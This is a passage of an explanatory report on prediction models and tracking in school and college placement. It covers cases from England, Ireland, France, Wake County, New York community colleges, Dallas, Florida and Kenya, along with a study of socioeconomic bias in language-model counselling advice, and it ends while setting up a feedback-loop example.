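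The model's critics were right about students like Amina, and replacing it with teachers' grades removed the limit on strong students at schools with weak results. But the change did not reduce private schools' lead in top grades. According to Ofqual's figures, the gap between private schools and comprehensives at A or better was 23.8 points in 2019, 26.6 under the model and 27.7 in the final grades. At C or better, the gap fell from 15.6 points in 2019 to 10.0, partly because most private-school students already reached that level and had little room to improve.

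### Ireland's model without school history

Ireland also replaced its final school exam, the Leaving Certificate, with calculated grades in 2020. According to Chief Justice O'Donnell's (2022) Supreme Court judgment in a related case, *Burke v The Minister for Education*, schools submitted an estimated mark for each student, and the education department adjusted the marks by comparing them with estimates from across the country. The department had planned to take each school's past results into account, but on September 1, two weeks after England withdrew its model, the government decided to leave them out. Today FM reported that this was because school history might give average students at good schools an unfair advantage and unfairly hurt good students at disadvantaged ones.

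Freddie Sherry, a student at the fee-paying Belvedere College, challenged the decision in court. His teachers' estimates were worth 542 points toward university entry, but the department's adjustment reduced them to 487, and he missed a place to study pharmacy at Trinity College Dublin. He argued he had a legitimate expectation that his school's record would count.

Sherry's barrister told the court that draft models had shown that schools with historically poor results would benefit from the change, according to The Irish Times' *Model would have seen some Leaving Cert grades fall 70%, court hears*. The barrister added that the minister knew of these drafts days before ordering the change. The state replied that there was no reason to think Sherry would have done better if the model had included school history, RTÉ reported.

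In March 2021, Judge Charles Meenan dismissed *Sherry v Minister for Education*, a case with implications for more than 60 others, according to The Irish Times' *High Court judge dismisses lead challenge over Leaving Cert calculated grades process*. He ruled that the minister's decision was not arbitrary, unfair, irrational or unlawful. Irish Legal News' *Student fails to overturn calculated grades from the 2020 Leaving Certificate* reported his observation that unequal access to private schooling already made the system unequal, but that all students had the same opportunity once in the exam hall.

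If a school's estimates are far above the national average, its past results are one of the few ways to tell a strong class from a generous teacher. A model that ignores those results may reduce accurate estimates at a strong school, which is what Sherry believed had happened, but one that uses them may give a strong student at a weak school too low a grade. The court decided that the minister could lawfully choose between these risks. It did not have to decide which choice produced more accurate grades.

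### The school attended in French admissions

In France, a student's school can affect her admission to higher education even when her grades are known. Since 2018, students have applied to most higher education courses through a national platform, Parcoursup, but each course's admissions staff rank its applicants, often with the help of a formula. Staff who consider an applicant's lycée, or high school, may be trying to correct for strict or lenient grading. They may also be favoring schools with a good reputation.

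In a January 2019 decision, the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, concluded that favoring or penalizing applicants based on where their lycée is could amount to discrimination if it led a course to exclude them. In February 2020 the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, reported that some of the most oversubscribed university courses took the applicant's lycée into account, and called for courses to publish their ranking formulas.

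In April 2020, France's Constitutional Council ruled that after each admissions round, universities must publish the criteria they used and how far they relied on algorithms. This lets applicants find out whether their lycée counted, but the ruling does not itself forbid a course from considering it. A course that wanted only to correct for differences in grading between lycées could compare each lycée's grades with its students' national exam results, without weighing the lycée's reputation. Local norms would go further by comparing applicants with others from the same lycée.

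## Placing students by their predicted chance of passing a course

Ofqual's model held back strong students at weak schools because it was based on their schools' past results. A model that uses a student's own record can widen access, especially if it replaces a worse way of placing students. The best evidence comes from Wake County, North Carolina, where predictions replaced much of teachers' and counselors' discretion, and from seven New York colleges, where they replaced a placement test.

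### Wake County's 70 percent rule

In 2009–10, only 30 percent of Wake County's eighth graders took Algebra I, and low-income, Black and Hispanic students were less likely than others to take it. District leaders did not want to put every eighth grader in algebra because some had not taken the courses that lead up to it and the middle schools did not have enough teachers prepared to teach it. Instead, the district adopted a prediction model made by the software company SAS. Starting in 2010–11, it recommended accelerated math, the track that leads to algebra in eighth grade, for students with at least a 70 percent predicted chance of passing the state algebra exam. Officials hoped to find students whom teachers and counselors had overlooked.

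The cut-off was low enough that about 80 percent of the first two groups of seventh graders qualified. Within two years, the share of middle school students in accelerated math rose from a little over 40 percent to nearly 70 percent. Schools placed 71 percent of eligible students in the first year and 94 percent in the third, after a firm directive from the superintendent. Among eligible low-income students, the placement rate rose from 40 percent before the policy to almost 90 percent.

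*Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) compared students at the same school who had the same predicted chance of passing. Before the rule, the share of middle school years spent in accelerated math was 10.5 percentage points lower for low-income students than for other students. Under the rule, this gap fell to 2 or 3 points. The gap between Black and Hispanic students and their White and Asian schoolmates fell from 7.4 points to 1 or 2, which was not statistically different from zero. A later analysis by the same team, *Early Math Coursework and College Readiness* (2015), estimated smaller gaps before the rule, about 8 points for income and 4 for race, but found the same pattern.

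This is strong evidence that income and race had affected placement and that the rule largely stopped it, but weaker evidence that the predictions were fair. If every school placed students strictly by the score, there would be no placement gap between students with the same score, even if the score underestimated one group's chance of passing.

The overall gaps remained large because many low-income students were below the cut-off. Figures in Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues' *Objective course placement and college readiness* (2017) imply that 44 percent of low-income seventh graders in the first two years took accelerated math, compared with 78 percent of other students. Some schools also split the advanced courses into sections by score, so two students in accelerated math could be in different kinds of class.

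### Results for students near the cut-off

Dougherty and colleagues tested whether the newly placed students could cope by comparing students just above the cut-off of 70 with students just below it. Perdomo and colleagues later used the same method in Wisconsin. About 36 percent of students just above the cut-off took accelerated math, while about 12 percent of those just below it took it anyway, so crossing the cut-off changed the placement of about 24 students in every 100. Most of the eligible students near the cut-off who didn't take the course seem to have opted out.

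The researchers attributed any difference in later results to those 24. In eleventh grade, for instance, students just above the cut-off were about 3.3 percentage points more likely to take precalculus than those just below it. Dividing 3.3 by 24 gives an estimate that about 14 percent of the students moved by the rule were still on the accelerated track. The table gives this estimate, in percent, for each year and group.

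| Course and grade | All | Low-income | Not low-income | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra I, eighth | 62 | 50 | 89 | 66 | 60 |
| Geometry, ninth | 41 | 34 | 64 | 53 | 32 |
| Algebra II, tenth | 24 | 14 | 52 | 31 | 20 |
| Precalculus, eleventh | 14 | 5 | 41 | 34 | −6 |

A share cannot be negative, so the negative estimate reflects the wide margins of error, which run from about 1 to 27 percent for the overall precalculus figure. But the difference by income is large and appears in every year. Low-income students earned lower grades in their first accelerated class. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that the other students may have had more help at home or used the district's optional tutoring more, but they had no good data on who attended the tutoring.

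About 90 percent of the students moved by the rule passed their seventh-grade course, but only 11 percent got an A or a B. Their scores on the state's ordinary math tests did not clearly change. They did better on a tenth-grade test of college readiness, and the share planning to attend a four-year college rose by 25 percentage points. The rule may mainly have changed when students took some courses, since 74 percent of students just below the cut-off had taken geometry by the end of high school and 58 percent had taken Algebra II. Acceleration had no statistically clear effect on whether students took precalculus.

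The model also overestimated these students' chances. Only about 40 percent of those who reached algebra in eighth grade passed the state exam, although the model predicted a 70 percent chance for students at the cut-off. One possible reason is that most earlier students had taken algebra in ninth grade or later. If the model was based on their results, it would overestimate the chances of eighth graders. The 40 percent figure also leaves out students who would have taken accelerated math without the rule, who may have been more motivated. SAS does not publish the model, so outsiders can't easily check either explanation.

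Whether the district should have set a higher cut-off depends partly on how much a C or D in a harder class harms a student, compared with never getting the chance to take it.

Wake County still uses the score, but no longer on its own. Under its *Middle School Mathematics Placement Guidelines 2025-2026*, a student entering sixth grade can take accelerated math if her predicted chance of success in the first high school math course is at least 70 percent, or if she scored at one of the two highest levels on her latest state math test. If she scored at the highest level, state law requires the school to place her in accelerated math. Parents and teachers can ask the principal for a higher placement, but only a parent can ask for a lower one.

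By eighth grade, a student's earlier placement can matter more than her predicted chance of passing. To take the high school course that year, she must normally have passed the accelerated course in seventh grade or scored at the highest level on the state test. A student in the ordinary class with an 80 percent predicted chance would usually have to wait to take it.

### The experiment at seven colleges

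Wake County's model used only test scores. The algorithms that Bergman and colleagues built for seven community colleges in the State University of New York system also used high school grades. The other inputs varied by college and included how long ago a student left school, whether she had an ordinary diploma or an equivalency certificate, and sometimes her class rank or state exam scores. None of the algorithms used race, sex or income. They were trained to predict whether a student would earn a C or better in her first college-level math or English course.

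These extra inputs improved the predictions considerably. The colleges had been using the ACCUPLACER, the most common college placement test in the United States. Its scores explained about 10 percent of the variation in who passed math, and typically less than 1 percent in English. High school grades typically explained another 10 percent in both subjects, so even the better model left most of the variation unexplained. Knowing which high school a student had attended added little. The high school mattered much more in the Chicago study, but that study predicted college graduation rather than passing a single course.

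Each college's faculty chose its own cut-offs, using a spreadsheet that predicted how many students each cut-off would place in the college-level course and how many of them would pass. In the researchers' hypothetical example, the test places 40 percent of students in college English, and 60 percent of those pass. An algorithm with a cut-off of 45 percent places 75 percent of students and has the same pass rate. The pass rate is higher than the cut-off because 45 percent is the lowest predicted chance among the students placed, and most have a higher one. Faculty generally chose to keep pass rates the same and place more students in the college-level course.

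Between 2016 and 2018, 12,526 new students took part in the experiment. The colleges randomly assigned each student to be placed by the test or by the algorithm, and neither the students nor their instructors knew which system had placed them.

| Effect of using the algorithm | Math | English |
|---|---|---|
| Students placed higher than the test would have placed them | 15 percent | 49 percent |
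| Students placed lower | 8 percent | 6 percent |
| Change in share placed in the college-level course | +6.6 points | +32 points |
| Change in share taking that course in the first term | +2.6 points | +14 points |
| Change in share passing it in the first term | +1.9 points | +7 points |

The gains shrink from row to row because students did not have to take the course right away, and some who took it failed. Students placed by the algorithm passed 63 percent of the college credits they attempted, compared with 64 percent for those placed by the test. They took 1.1 fewer remedial credits, down from an average of 3.5, and earned 0.56 more college credits, or about a fifth of a typical course. For the earliest group, the advantage was at least as large two and a half years later.

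The average student saved $150. The algorithm cost the colleges $140 more per student than the test in the first year and $40 more to operate after that. Much of the initial cost came from typing in high school transcripts by hand.

The algorithm was better than the test at choosing students. Students whom only the algorithm would have admitted passed more often than those whom only the test would have admitted, by 10 percentage points in math and 12 in English. But some of the increase in English placements probably came from admitting more students. Because the test predicted so little in English, a college might have lowered the test's cut-off and admitted many more students without much change in its pass rate. The experiment did not include that option, which would have required no transcripts.

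The algorithm narrowed some gaps but not others. Placement in college English rose more for Black students than for White students, and placement in college math rose more for women than for men. Hispanic students' placement in college math also rose, but by less than White students'.

### Unwarranted disparity

A gap in placement rates does not by itself show that a placement system treats two groups differently, because one group may be better prepared. Bergman and colleagues therefore measured *unwarranted disparity*, the difference in placement between groups whose members would do equally well if placed. It is

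D = s × (gap among students who would pass) + (1 − s) × (gap among students who would not)

where each gap is the difference between the two groups' placement rates, and s is the share of all students who would pass the college-level course if placed in it.

Here is an invented example with equal numbers of White and Black students:

| | White students placed | Black students placed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
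| Among those who would pass | 70 percent | 50 percent | 20 points |
| Among those who would not pass | 40 percent | 30 percent | 10 points |

Suppose 65 percent of White students and 55 percent of Black students would pass, so s is 60 percent. The unwarranted disparity is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10, or 16 points. The ordinary gap in placement rates is slightly larger, at 18.5 points, because a higher share of White students would pass.

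The calculation requires knowing how students would do in a course that many of them never took. The researchers had nearly all the data they needed for this at one of the seven colleges. There, 99 percent of students would have qualified for college English under at least one of the college's two placement systems, and 93 percent would have qualified for college math. The college had assigned students to the systems at random, so the researchers could observe results for a random sample of those whom each system would admit. For the few students whom neither system would admit, they calculated the disparity twice, first assuming that all would pass and then that none would.

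The table shows the disparities at that college in percentage points. A positive number means the system favored White students or men. The figures for the test are the lower of the two estimates.

| | Test, math | Algorithm, math | Test, English | Algorithm, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White students | 15 | 6.0 to 6.8 | 21 | 0.5 |
| Hispanic and White students | 14 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 13 | 0 |
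| Women and men | 13 | 1.9 to 2.0 | −2.7 | −0.5 |

Under the test, about 80 percent of the gap in math placement between Black and White students was unwarranted. The algorithm cut this unwarranted disparity by more than half, to 6 or 7 points, and it was the only statistically significant disparity the algorithm produced.

These results come from one college, and the English results call for caution. Since at least one of the two systems would have admitted 99 percent of students, the algorithm must have admitted nearly everyone whom the test rejected. A rule that admits so many students cannot treat groups very differently. The college might have achieved some of the same reduction by lowering the cut-off on its test or by abolishing remedial English placement.

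### Training data from admitted students

At the same college, Bergman and colleagues could measure how much harm the selective labels problem does. They compared a model trained only on students the test would have admitted with one trained without this restriction. They measured error as the average squared difference between a student's predicted chance of passing and her result, counting a pass as 1 and anything else as 0.

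In math, the restriction made almost no difference, with an error of 0.23 for the restricted model and 0.22 for the other. In English, the restricted model's error was 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the other. The restricted English model did worse than giving every student a 50 percent chance of passing, which would produce an error of 0.25. It gave less weight to both test scores and high school GPA, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with those of the other model, compared with 0.94 in math.

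All seven colleges trained their algorithms on students who had gone straight into college-level courses, so their English algorithms may have had the same weakness. The algorithms still did better than the test they replaced. To get an accurate English model, a college could admit a small random sample of the students it would normally reject and include their results when training the next version.

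### Placing students where they would gain most

The experiment also let Bergman and colleagues estimate who would benefit from each course, which can't be done with ordinary records. When the two systems disagreed about a student, as they did for 2,913 students in math and 6,829 in English, the random assignment decided whether the student went into the remedial course or the college-level one. Bergman and colleagues used a causal forest, a method that looks for kinds of students who gain more or less than average from a placement, to estimate how many credits each student would earn in either course.

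Few students gained from remedial courses. A rule that gave each student the placement with the larger estimated benefit would send 90 percent to college-level math and 94 percent to college-level English. It would change 63 percent of the math placements and 21 percent of the English placements made by a rule based on the chance of passing. A student with a 35 percent chance of passing college math may fall below the cut-off but still earn more credits by trying the course than by spending a term in a remedial class.

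The cut-off protects students from failing, but the remedial course appears to have been the worse choice for most of them. The estimates measure credits rather than learning. They are also based on students whom one of the systems would have admitted, so they provide less evidence about the weakest students, whom both would have sent to remedial classes. The existing remedial courses may also have been poor, and Bergman and colleagues argue for redesigning them.

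### Universal screening and automatic enrollment

Much of Wake County's success may have come from starting to consider every student and making the harder class the usual placement for those who qualified. A school can do both with an ordinary test score instead of a prediction.

The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida school district that used to test children for its gifted program only if a parent or teacher referred them. In 2005, the district began universal screening, giving every second grader a short ability test and sending those with high scores for the full evaluation. The standard for admission stayed the same, but the share of disadvantaged children in gifted classes rose by 180 percent, the share of Hispanic children by 130 percent, and the share of Black children by 80 percent. Parents and teachers had been missing many children who already qualified.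 The district later suspended the screening because of budget cuts, and the disparities returned.

*Automatic enrollment* applies a similar idea to advanced courses, and families can decline. In 2019–20, Dallas began placing students in honors classes from sixth grade on if they had met the state's grade-level standard in fifth grade. Previously, students had needed a recommendation or a parent's request.

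No other Texas district is quite like Dallas, so *Closing the Gaps* (Vargas Castaño, Antoine and Miller, 2026) compares it with a weighted average of four districts, chosen because together they closely matched Dallas before the policy. Houston made up 39.5 percent of this average, San Antonio 28.2 percent, and two Houston-area districts the rest. The policy increased the share of students who took Algebra I before high school by 11.7 percentage points. None of the 46 other large districts the study examined had as large an increase relative to its own comparison group.

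| Share taking Algebra I before high school | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| White students | 44.7 percent | 50.5 percent |
| Hispanic students | 23.4 percent | 37.2 percent |
| Black students | 15.4 percent | 20.1 percent |

The gap between Hispanic and White students narrowed by 7.6 points compared with the four districts, but the gap between Black and White students did not change significantly. The main reason was that fewer Black students were eligible. In fifth grade, 35 percent of Black students met the standard, compared with 54 percent of Hispanic students and 70 percent of White students. Black students were also more likely to leave the district before high school, often for places without automatic enrollment. Among students in ordinary sixth-grade math, only 9 percent of Black students later reached early algebra, about half the rate for the other two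 groups, though the researchers had to guess who was in honors classes from their classmates' scores. The district's own unpublished figures suggest that the gap between Black and White students may have narrowed recently.

The height of the cut-off probably matters too. In Schwartz's *Can One Change in Middle School Get More Students to Take Algebra* (2025), the education researcher Elizabeth Huffaker notes that Wake County's cut-off was lower than Dallas's. Wake County's was at about the 35th percentile in the state, while Trey Miller, one of the Dallas researchers, puts the Dallas cut-off at roughly the top 40 percent. The lower cut-off let in more students from disadvantaged groups, but also the students who went on to fail the algebra exam more often than predicted. Pass rates fell in Dallas too, but only from nearly 100 percent to about 90 percent for one group of students.

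Several states now require automatic enrollment. The Education Commission of the States' *Expanding Advanced Course Auto-Enrollment in Texas and Washington* (2025) counted at least seven that had introduced such policies. Their cut-offs differ:

- *Texas*: a 2023 law covers sixth graders who scored in the top 40 percent on the fifth-grade math test. Some districts go further and enroll everyone, with extra support.
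- *Washington*: high schools must enroll students who meet the state standard in the next most rigorous course, in English and social studies as well as math.
- *North Carolina*: a 2019 law covers students at the highest level on the state math test, in grades six and up.

Washington's policy raised the share of proficient students taking advanced math by about 4 percentage points, and by about 5 points among those from low-income families, according to a 2025 study by Austin and colleagues that Vargas Castaño and colleagues summarize. Grades did not clearly fall.

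A prediction model is most useful when it uses information that the simple rule leaves out, as it did with high school grades at the seven colleges. If its only inputs are past scores on similar tests, a cut-off on the latest test may work nearly as well, and parents can check the result themselves. The model still has some advantage for a student who had a bad day on the latest test, because it also uses her earlier scores.

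### Preparation gaps and missing courses

In North Carolina, most of the remaining inequality comes from differences in who qualifies. According to the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *Advanced Courses in Mathematics* (2025), 70,763 students were eligible for automatic enrollment in 2025–26, and schools placed 92 percent of them in advanced courses. The rate was 92 percent for White students, 90 percent for Hispanic students and 86 percent for Black students. If schools had placed eligible Black students at the same rate as White students, about 345 more Black students would have been in advanced courses.

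But Black students made up less than 8 percent of the 70,763 eligible students, compared with about a quarter of the state's public school students. To match that share, roughly 12,000 more Black students would have needed to qualify in place of others. Better compliance with the law can close only a small part of this gap, because most of it arises before students take the test.

Unwarranted disparity does not measure this inequality either. If years of substitute teachers have left a student unable to pass college math, her placement in a remedial class counts as warranted. A college can reduce its unwarranted disparity to zero and still send students from poorly resourced high schools to remedial classes more often than other students.

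Teacher shortages also limit automatic enrollment. North Carolina's law requires districts to offer advanced math "when practicable". In 2025–26, 17 of the state's 115 districts placed no more than 70 percent of their eligible students, including two that placed fewer than 15 percent. Some of these students had chosen not to take the course, and the state has no count of parents who declined in writing, but smaller districts reported trouble finding math teachers. Remote districts in Washington have the same problem, and many use online courses or share teachers through regional agencies. Texas has expanded its statewide catalog of online courses for students whose schools don't offer the ones they need, but the student's district has to pay for them.

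## What a track does to students and to the next model's data

A placement can change how much a student learns, which courses she can take next and what her teachers expect of her. These effects later appear in the records used to train the next model. Researchers have disagreed for forty years about whether tracking helps or harms students. Some serious studies have found that it helps everyone, others that it helps only some strong students, and still others that it widens the gap between rich and poor students without raising average scores.

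### Teaching in lower tracks

The education researcher Jeannie Oakes made the best-known case against tracking in her 1985 book *Keeping Track*, which compared classes at different levels in 25 American junior and senior high schools. High-track classes spent more time on instruction, and their students more often wrote essays and solved unfamiliar problems. Low-track classes relied more on worksheets and drills, and their teachers spent more time keeping order. Poor and non-White students were more likely to be in the low tracks, so they often got worse teaching than richer White students at the same school.

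Later research found a similar pattern. Dee and Huffaker cite evidence that lower-level classes more often have novice teachers, and that teachers who think their students have little room to grow make lessons less demanding. A student's track, like her school, can therefore make her less likely to have an experienced teacher.

Oakes's observations can't show how much tracking itself lowered students' scores, because low-track students started out behind. Measuring that effect would require an experiment or something close to one.

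### A randomized experiment in Kenya

In 2005, 121 primary schools in western Kenya, each with a single first-grade class of about 90 children, got money to hire a second teacher and split the class in two. For *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking* (2011), Duflo, Dupas and Kremer randomly chose 60 of the schools to divide the children into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. The other 61 divided them at random. Every school also assigned its two teachers to the classes at random, so the lower-scoring half was as likely as the higher-scoring half to get either teacher.

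After 18 months, test scores were 0.14 standard deviations higher in the schools that tracked students. Adjusted for earlier scores, the gain was 0.19 for the top half and 0.16 for the bottom half. The advantage was still about the same size a year after the program ended.

Duflo and colleagues explain the result with a model of what a student learns:

later score = earlier score + f(classmates' average score) + g(teacher's effort) × h(distance)

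The distance is the gap between the student's level and the level at which the teacher aims the lessons. As the gap grows, h shrinks, and a student too far from that level gets nothing from the lessons. Tracking gives a weak student weaker classmates, which lowers f, but it can also bring the lessons closer to her level, which raises h. In Kenya the increase in h had the larger effect. Teachers there had reason to aim at the top of a mixed class, since schools' reputations depended on a national exam that many weaker students left school before taking. A teacher who taught only the lower half of the students had to aim lower.

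The gains for weak students might be smaller in a country where teachers already give them more attention. Duflo and colleagues expected their result to apply best where teachers have incentives to focus on strong students.

### Separate classes for high achievers in Florida

The Florida district that introduced universal screening for its gifted program also tracked students in an unusual way. From 2004, any school with at least one gifted child in fourth or fifth grade had to open a separate class for that grade. Most schools had only five or six gifted children per grade, so they filled the remaining seats with the students who had scored highest on the previous year's state tests.

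Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Can Tracking Raise the Test Scores of High-Ability Minority Students?*, compared students who just made it into these classes with students who just missed out. Black and Hispanic students who got a seat scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher in reading and math in fourth grade, and the gains lasted until at least sixth grade. White students gained little or nothing. Card and Giuliano also compared fourth-grade cohorts that had a separate class with cohorts that had none because they had no gifted child, and found no sign that separate classes harmed the students who stayed in ordinary ones.

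Each school used local norms, ranking its own students, so most of the seats in poor neighborhoods went to Black and Hispanic children who would not have qualified as gifted. Between 2009 and 2012, Black and Hispanic students made up 58 percent of the district's fourth graders, 40 percent of those classified as gifted, and 50 percent of those in the separate classes.

Card and Giuliano suggest that students gained from the separate classes because low expectations and pressure from classmates had been holding them back. In ordinary classes, Black and Hispanic students scored lower than White students with the same measured cognitive ability, and the separate classes closed that gap. Teachers in the separate classes were no more effective than others and used the same textbooks, and changes in teachers and classmates together accounted for only about 10 percent of the improvement. Card and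 Giuliano's explanation fits the data, but they reached it mainly by ruling out others and did not measure teachers' expectations directly.

### Countries that track early

Some countries send children to different types of school at age ten, while others keep them together until 15 or 16. Because these countries also differ in many other ways, Hanushek and Woessmann (2006), in *Does Educational Tracking Affect Performance and Inequality?*, measured how much inequality in test scores changed within each country between primary school, before tracking begins, and secondary school. Inequality grew more in countries that tracked early, and there was weaker evidence that early tracking lowered average scores.

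*Early tracking and different types of inequalities in achievement* repeats this method with data from 21 rounds of international tests. Tracking clearly widened the gap between children from richer and poorer families, and the study found no evidence that it raised performance. The estimates varied considerably between datasets because each covers only a few countries, so a finding based on a single pair of tests deserves some doubt.

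Terrin and Triventi (2022), in *The Effect of School Tracking on Student Achievement and Inequality*, combined results from 53 publications on secondary schools. The average effect of tracking on achievement was −0.063 standard deviations, which was not statistically different from zero. Tracking increased inequality by 0.117 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error. They compare this with the 0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations that students typically gain in a school year, so the increase equals between a third and almost half of a year's learning.

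Terrin and Triventi included only studies of how tracking affects a whole school system. They left out the Kenyan experiment, which took place in primary schools, and studies of how getting into a higher track affects an individual student. A student can gain from moving up even if tracking doesn't benefit the system as a whole.

Tracking students into different classes within a school can also increase inequality. Antonovics, Black and colleagues, in *Patterns, Determinants and Consequences of Ability Tracking*, examined grades four through eight in Texas from 2011 to 2019. Schools sorted students by ability into classrooms much more than districts sorted them into schools. On average, this classroom tracking slightly raised the scores of stronger students, which widened the gap between them and weaker students.

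### Putting students back together

Studies of *detracking*, in which schools combine classes they used to separate, mostly find that it helps low-achieving students. The review *Four decades of research on the effects of detracking reform* found that these students gained between 0.11 and 0.28 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method, while average and strong students neither gained nor lost. The result for low-achieving students comes from only six studies.

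The Bay Area trial that Dee and Huffaker analyzed is stronger evidence, since the district assigned ninth graders at random. Some students below grade level took the usual remedial pre-algebra class. Others went straight into Algebra 1 with classmates at or near grade level, and their Algebra 1 teachers had special training and extra time to plan.

About half of the students placed in algebra had to repeat it or take a bridge course the next year. The other half went on to geometry, compared with only one student from the remedial class. By the end of high school, 21 percent of the students placed in algebra had passed Algebra II, compared with 9 percent of those placed in the remedial class. On the eleventh-grade state math test, the algebra group scored 0.2 standard deviations higher, roughly an extra year of learning at that age. After a correction for testing several groups, the p-value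 was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Students who had started at grade level scored no lower in the mixed classes.

The trial temporarily set back students slightly below grade level. In the mixed classes, they didn't get the double period of algebra they would normally have had. They were 13 percentage points less likely to have passed geometry by the end of tenth grade, but they had caught up a year later.

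The trial can't separate the effect of the harder course from that of the teacher training, which may have been essential. California had already tried early algebra on a large scale, and the share of its eighth graders taking it rose from 16 percent in 1999 to 65 percent in 2013. Dee and Huffaker cite substantial research, from California and elsewhere, which found that moving weaker students into algebra early tended to harm them.

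San Francisco tried to remove tracking from math. Starting in 2014–15, the district stopped offering algebra in eighth grade so that everyone would take it in ninth. The share of students taking Advanced Placement math, which can earn college credit, initially fell by 6 percentage points, mostly because fewer Asian students took calculus, then partly recovered as students found other ways to move through math faster. Large racial gaps in advanced math remained. According to EdSurge's *Revisiting the Legacy of San Francisco’s Detracking Experiment* (2024), supporters argued that the district had removed tracking without seriously reducing calculus enrollment, but the district has since ended the policy.

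In *When Should Students Take Algebra?*, Blad (2026) describes new research suggesting that students who are ready for algebra in middle school do better if they take it then, and that waiting a year isn't enough on its own for those who aren't ready.

### Why the results differ

Tracking seems to do the least harm when the lower group has equally good teachers and studies the same material.

| Setting | Teachers of the lower group | What the lower group studied | Result for weaker students |
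|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, first grade | Chosen at random | The same national curriculum | Gained 0.16 standard deviations from tracking |
| Florida, fourth grade | About as effective as in the separate class | The same curriculum and textbooks | No clear effect |
| Bay Area, ninth grade | About as experienced as in algebra | Pre-algebra, a year behind | Scored 0.2 lower than in algebra with trained teachers |
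| Countries that track early | Sometimes less trained | Often a different type of school | Larger gaps by family background |

Terrin and Triventi report that, until recently, teachers for Germany's academic track trained longer than teachers for the other tracks. The detracking review concludes that schools have the most reason to combine classes where the lower tracks have had fewer resources.

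The Bay Area result shows that equally experienced teachers are not enough if students can't move up. A ninth grader in pre-algebra had to skip a course or take two at once to reach geometry in tenth grade, and about 99 percent did not reach it. In Kenya, by contrast, nearly all the children were back in a single class once the program ended.

This explanation comes from comparing studies that also differ in students' ages, countries and methods, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the harm from a mistaken prediction depends heavily on the school. A wrong placement is much easier to undo when it lasts a year and the class has the same curriculum as the others than when it determines the rest of a student's math courses.

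### How teachers respond to predictions

A score can also affect a student through the people who see it. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson tested this at a California elementary school in the 1960s. They picked about a fifth of the students at random and told teachers that a new test had shown these children were about to make rapid progress. By the end of the year, these children had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, mainly in first and second grade.

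Many researchers doubted the result, and later attempts to repeat it had mixed success. Stephen Raudenbush reviewed 18 such experiments in 1984 and found that the effect largely disappeared if teachers had known their students for more than two weeks before receiving the false information. This suggests that risk scores could have the most influence on students who have just arrived at a school, such as Wisconsin's incoming ninth graders.

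Teachers' expectations can also affect whether students finish college. In *Teacher Expectations Matter* (2020), Nicholas Papageorge, Seth Gershenson and Kyung Min Kang used a national survey of students who were in tenth grade in 2002. Two teachers of each student had said how far they expected the student to go in school, and the researchers used the cases where the two disagreed to study the effect of their expectations. They estimated that a 10 percent increase in a teacher's expectation that a student would finish college raised the student's chance of doing so by about 1.2 percent.

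Teachers were too optimistic on average, but White teachers were less optimistic about Black students than about White students. Their expectations for Black students were therefore more accurate, which probably put those students at a disadvantage. A well-calibrated model could likewise lower a student's chances of success if its forecast replaced a counselor's unrealistic hopes that were helping her.

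Dutta describes a more direct danger, in which a low prediction leads a college to give a student less support and so helps cause the failure. Ordinary accuracy checks can't detect this because the student fails as predicted.

### Risk scores and the choice of a major

Advisers at many American colleges see a risk score for each student. In March 2021, The Markup reported that several large public universities used race as an input to such scores in software from the company EAB. Some of the universities' documents called race a "high impact predictor". At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the software rated Black men as high risk 3.9 times as often as White men, and Black women 2.8 times as often as White women.

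The software could also show advisers how a student's risk would change if she switched majors. Researchers who spoke to The Markup worried that this would push Black students and other students of color out of math and science and into majors that the software rated as safer. The reporting showed that advisers could steer students this way but did not measure how many students changed majors because of a score. Texas A&M University removed race from its model within weeks, though other inputs can carry some of the same information.

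Dutta sees a legitimate use for comparing majors. A student struggling in engineering might want to know that similar students did well in data analytics. But he argues that the student must make the decision, and that a system that quietly nudges first-generation or minority students out of engineering is a form of tracking. It would also leave the college with little data on whether these students would have succeeded in engineering.

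### Advice from language models

Schools have also begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for counseling. These models learned from enormous amounts of text instead of a district's student records. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

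The researchers wrote 900 short descriptions of students and asked each model to answer as an experienced school counselor. They changed only the student's label, such as "low-income", "affluent" or "Hispanic male", and compared the answers with those for "a student". The questions covered college plans, course placement, gifted programs and other decisions. Each had four possible answers, scored from 1 to 4, and the models gave 243,000 answers in total.

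Socioeconomic bias was the strongest and most consistent. When the description contained only the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points lower than "a student" on questions about their plans after graduation and affluent students scored 0.39 higher, a gap of almost a full point on a four-point scale. The models also recommended affluent students more often for advanced courses and gifted programs.

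Racial bias was less uniform. Asian students generally got more favorable answers. African American women also got more favorable answers on college questions, whereas human teachers usually show the opposite bias. Hispanic men got less favorable answers on gifted programs. Most comparisons showed no clear bias, and only 111 of 756 were statistically significant.

Giving the models concrete figures, such as a grade average of 2.8 and attendance of 88 percent, instead of vague descriptions reduced their average bias from 0.19 points to 0.07. But DeepSeek Reasoner did not become less biased. GPT-5.2 was the least biased overall, while Grok favored affluent students over low-income ones the most.

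Adamczyk and colleagues conclude that schools should give such systems detailed, objective information about each student. This would reduce the influence of a label like "low-income", but it would not remove the school's own influence on students' grades and attendance. The researchers note that their study, which used invented students, can't show whether real ones would be harmed. Models released since the test may also behave differently.

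### The feedback loop over two cohorts

In the two-school example, the model gives each of the 100 students at School A an 80 percent chance of passing algebra and each of the 100 at School B, which has no qualified teacher, a 50 percent chance. A cut-off of 70 percent therefore admits everyone at School A and no one at School B. Suppose the district now retrains the model after each cohort.

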